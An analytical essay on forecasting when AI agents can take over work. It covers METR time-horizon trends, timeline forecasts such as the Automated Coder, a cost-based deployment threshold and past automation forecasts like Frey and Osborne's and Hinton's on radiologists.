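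Published tasks also leak into training data. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private for this reason, whereas anyone can download the 220 GDPval tasks on which OpenAI reports its scores. For payroll tasks, a builder can also change the names, hours and tax rates for every test and calculate new correct answers. This stops an agent from memorising answers, but not from practising the format. To check for leaks, the builder can write a few entirely new tasks each year. If agents do much better on the old tasks than on the new ones and the clerks do not, the old tasks have probably leaked.

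A job changes once agents do some of the work, and this objection to the benchmark has no good answer. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients who post AI-related projects combine tasks in new ways, offer larger budgets and ask for more hours. If payroll clerks come to spend much of the day reviewing an agent's drafts, the time shares in the inventory will be out of date. The builder can repeat the survey every year, add tasks such as finding the mistake in an agent's pay run, and keep the old edition so that scores remain comparable over time. But the builder can't survey anyone about the new job until some employers have reorganised the work.

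## Forecasting when agents can be deployed

The payroll benchmark would show which duties an agent can take over today, but an employer deciding whether to train new clerks also wants to know when agents will be able to do the rest. The simplest way to forecast this is to assume that time horizons will keep doubling at the same rate and calculate when they will reach a week or a month of human work.

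### Extending the trend to a month

Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one month, or about 167 working hours, as their target. New employees begin to finish their induction and do valuable work after about a month, so an agent with that horizon might be able to learn a project's background as a new employee does.

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. A horizon of 167 hours, or one month of work, is 91 times as long, which is six and a half doublings. At 207 days per doubling, an agent would reach it in 3.7 years, in December 2028. Because o3 was above the long-run trend line, the line itself doesn't reach 167 hours until mid-2029. Kwa and colleagues gave a range that starts in mid-2028 and ends in mid-2030 in one part of the paper and mid-2031 in another. At the faster growth rate of 2024 and early 2025, the date would be 2027 or even late 2026.

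That range accounts for measurement errors, such as a lucky choice of tasks, but not for a change in the trend or differences between test tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues considered the larger uncertainties. They expected that training models to act as agents, and eventually using AI to do AI research, would probably speed up growth, while limits on computing power could slow it.

### How the forecasts have fared

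Time horizons have so far grown faster than the long-run trend. In January 2026 METR noted that they had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, whereas a doubling every 207 days would have given a factor of 2.5. Starting from o3 and growing at the long-run rate, horizons would reach a 40-hour week in October 2027. If The Information is right that the best models of late 2026 already finish about a week's work, they are roughly a year ahead of that trend. Reaching a month's work would take two more doublings, which at the reported 3.6 months each would happen around the middle of 2027.

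In January, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of 2026, which allowed for some of this speed because the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. But going from the previous best of five hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 1.3 of them within five weeks. In March, Cotra guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

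Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such forecasts. Most people on one forecasting panel expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's early forecasts were also too slow, partly because they gave weight to the chance that growth would return to its older rate.

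Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, even though they underestimated how well agents would score on tests. This is a reason to be wary of inferring labour market effects from test scores.

Some forecasts were too fast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably good arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described AI automating AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

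### A forecast that moved away from horizons

In early 2026, the same group used METR's horizons to forecast the date of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the estimated doubling time had fallen from five and a half months to four. Another was that Kokotajlo had been impressed by Opus 4.6 and now thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. That change of opinion alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

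By August the group saw "huge weaknesses" in the method (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about how far growth will accelerate, and METR notes that this assumption alone can move the group's date from 2028 to 2050.

They therefore added a method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The excess takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If today's uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that METR thinks is biased downwards, the same calculation gives May 2029. The three authors'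 medians that August ran from November 2027 to January 2030, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that the date would fall after October 2070.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in November because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they concluded from the assessment that AI was already making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the boldest of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human team without AI.

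One supporting calculation extrapolates from Anthropic's record of how much of its research and development AI handles, and gives a date of late 2027. But that record also reflects how much work staff choose to delegate, and the last tasks left to humans may be the hardest. The November forecast also depends heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not the main input.

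### Between a horizon and a job

Even an employer who knew next year's horizon exactly could use it to plan only if the trend held at the task lengths that matter, the test tasks resembled the job, the agent reached the success rate the job requires, and checking the agent's work cost less than doing the work.

Cotra doubts that time horizons mean much beyond a few weeks. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a team would normally split a month-long project into parts, and would almost always split a year-long one. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Agents could then be deployed on large projects well before they reach a one-year horizon. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project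 benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself be a two-month task.

METR gives some reasons why its tasks may differ from real work in ways that overstate agents' abilities. Benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two, which could select for the kinds of work where progress is fastest. AI companies also train models extensively on tasks that a program can score, including tasks like METR's. SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, is an exception to the general pattern that models fail more often on longer tasks. The price of a job did not correlate with a model's success, although price should roughly track the hours an engineer would need. METR's author did not know why. For work like that, a longer time horizon would not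 indicate which jobs an agent could take on next.

Checking agents' work may already be the biggest constraint on using them in programming. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes an October Ars Technica report on a study of coding agents, in which human review "absorbed" the efficiency gains. Programmers using agents produced more code but no more finished software.

### The success rate worth paying for

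Costs turn a success rate into a decision. Let V be the value of a successful result, L the average loss from a failure, C the cost of checking each result and p the agent's chance of success. The expected gain from giving the agent a task is:

gain = p × V − (1 − p) × L − C

The gain is positive, and the agent worth deploying, if:

p > (L + C) / (V + L)

Suppose a success is worth 100 (V) and each attempt costs 10 (C). If a failure costs 50, as it might when the agent drafts a reply that a clerk reads before sending, the agent needs to succeed at least 40% of the time (60/150). If a failure costs 5,000, as it might when the agent files a tax return, it needs to succeed about 98% of the time (5,010/5,100).

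METR's curve converts these thresholds into time horizons. For the table, we assume a task that takes a person two hours, a slope of b = 0.7, and a time horizon that doubles every 131 days.

| Loss from a failure | Success needed | 50% horizon needed | Wait after the first job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 1.3 hours | none |
| 500 | 85% | 11 hours | 13 months |
| 5,000 | 98% | 107 hours | 27 months |

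All three tasks take a person the same amount of time and are equally hard for the agent, yet an employer should deploy the agent on the last one more than two years after the first. The wait is also uncertain because the curves differ widely at high success rates. A constant hazard gives 24 months, while the Weibull curve gives 41 months.

The rule compares the agent with leaving the work undone. Usually a person could do it instead, at some cost W. If that person never fails, the condition becomes:

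p > 1 − (W − C) / (V + L)

When W is 60, the thresholds rise to 67% and 99%. If checking the work costs as much as doing it (C = W), the threshold is 100%, which no horizon is long enough to reach.

An employer can deploy an agent sooner by adding a second check instead of waiting for a better model. Suppose the check costs another 20 and catches nine out of ten failures before they do any harm. The average loss falls from 5,000 to 500, C rises to 30, and the first rule's threshold drops from 98% to 88%. The agent then needs a horizon of 15 hours instead of 107, which brings deployment forward by about a year. Forecasts based only on horizons leave out this kind of investment.

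### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Economists were forecasting automation from task data long before anyone measured a time horizon. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation (a probability above 70%), perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O\*NET ratings, including manual dexterity, originality and negotiation, and used it to estimate a probability for all 702 occupations in the study.

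Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in a 2016 paper for the OECD that people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but in a survey of individual workers, only 24% of those clerks could do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Arntz and colleagues related Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the tasks each worker reported, and calculated a risk for each person instead of each occupation. This lowered the estimated share of US jobs at high risk to about 9%.

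Frey and Osborne's main mistake was to treat an occupation as one thing that a machine either can or cannot do. They also misjudged some of the barriers to automation. They counted originality and artistic skill as barriers, but illustration and copywriting were among the first kinds of work done by generative AI.

Arntz and colleagues corrected the unit of analysis, but their 9% estimate still relies on the original experts' guesses about machines because it starts from Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The estimate also depends on the 70% threshold. Frey and Osborne's probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1, while the new ones clustered in the middle, so many jobs fell just below the threshold without becoming safe. When Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini repeated the exercise for 32 countries in 2018, they put 14% of jobs above 70% and another 32% between 50% and 70%.

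Both numbers were estimates of technical potential, with no threshold for when an employer would find automation worthwhile, but readers often took them as forecasts of job losses. Frey and Osborne's two decades run until 2033, so their forecast could still come true, though employment has shown little sign of it so far.

### The radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton made a narrower prediction in 2016. He told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists are still in demand, and Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake. In 2025, Hinton told The New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

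Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) timed radiologists in Vancouver and found that they spent about 36% of their working day reading images. A system that read every scan perfectly would still leave nearly two-thirds of the work, including conversations with surgeons and patients.

The deployment rule explains more of the delay. A missed tumour is an enormous loss, so the threshold is very high. Checking is also expensive, because a radiologist can confirm that a scan shows nothing only by looking at it, which is most of the work of reading it. C is therefore close to W, and even an excellent system saves little until hospitals and regulators are willing to skip the check. If AI makes reading cheaper, doctors may also order more scans.

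Forecasts about work seem to miss in this way more often than forecasts about tests. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by August. The only correct one was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses were about work: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a small and skewed sample, but they fit Todd's finding that test scores exceeded expectations while the economy did not.

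### When a large error costs only months

People who trust the trend have a good reply to most complaints about measurement. Kwa and colleagues argue that even if their horizons were off by a factor of ten, agents would still be doing software tasks of days or weeks in under a decade. Exponential growth makes up for a fixed error quickly:

delay = doubling time × log2(error)

| Horizon too long by a factor of | Doubling every 207 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
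|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 23 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| 33 | 34 months | 22 months | 15 months |

The first row is the systematic error in human times that ErnestScribbler considered, and the last is the gap Naam found between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's internal ones. At recent growth rates, even Naam's gap delays deployment by less than two years. A delay of that size makes rather little difference to a government planning how to respond to AI, but it matters more to a 20-year-old choosing a profession or a company about to sign a three-year contract.

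If a benchmark overstates an agent's time horizon, the deployment forecast is early by a fixed amount only if the ratio between the measured and real horizons stays constant. Suppose METR measures a horizon of 16 hours but the agent's horizon on real work is two hours. If the error remains eightfold, the agent reaches a one-month horizon on real work 13 months later than a forecast from the benchmark would predict. If the real horizon instead doubles every 262 days, half as often as the measured one, the agent takes 55 months to get there rather than 15, a delay of more than three years.

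METR doubts that errors which grow with task length have distorted the long-run trend much, because its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. A twofold error accumulated over that range would change the doubling time by only 8%. But forecasters now rely on the recent, faster growth, which covers far fewer doublings and the tasks with the fewest measured human times. If horizons seem to rise from two hours to 16 and a twofold error accumulates over that range, only two of the three doublings are real. A measured doubling time of 131 days would then become 197, almost exactly the long-run rate, and the apparent acceleration would disappear. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised the same concern about 2025.

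Naam argues that the gap on real work is widening, and OpenAI's records partly support this. The 50% horizon calculated from them grew nearly as fast as METR's, but the 80% horizon barely moved. At its pace between March and October, the 80% horizon would take between seven and ten years to reach eight hours. This estimate is fragile, but it shows how agents could be ready within months for a job that needs 50% reliability and still be years away from one that needs 80%.

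The reply would fail if the agent's success at some skill the benchmark doesn't test had a ceiling. Suppose a job requires the agent to finish the measurable part of a task and also to judge whether to consult a colleague, and it judges correctly 90% of the time. Its overall success can never exceed 90%, however long its horizon grows. This hardly matters on the task where a failure costs 50, since the agent reaches the 40% threshold once it succeeds at 44% of the measurable part. But on the task where a failure costs 5,000, the threshold is 98%, so the agent would never be ready to deploy.

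MIT Technology Review, as summarised by Newsroom America, says the central question about METR's new results is how far progress on tasks that a program can check carries over to work where success is harder to measure. That is close to asking whether such ceilings exist. METR's grades for evaluations designed by models rose over about a year, so the ceiling for that kind of work is at least rising. But two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and nobody has yet published a longer series.
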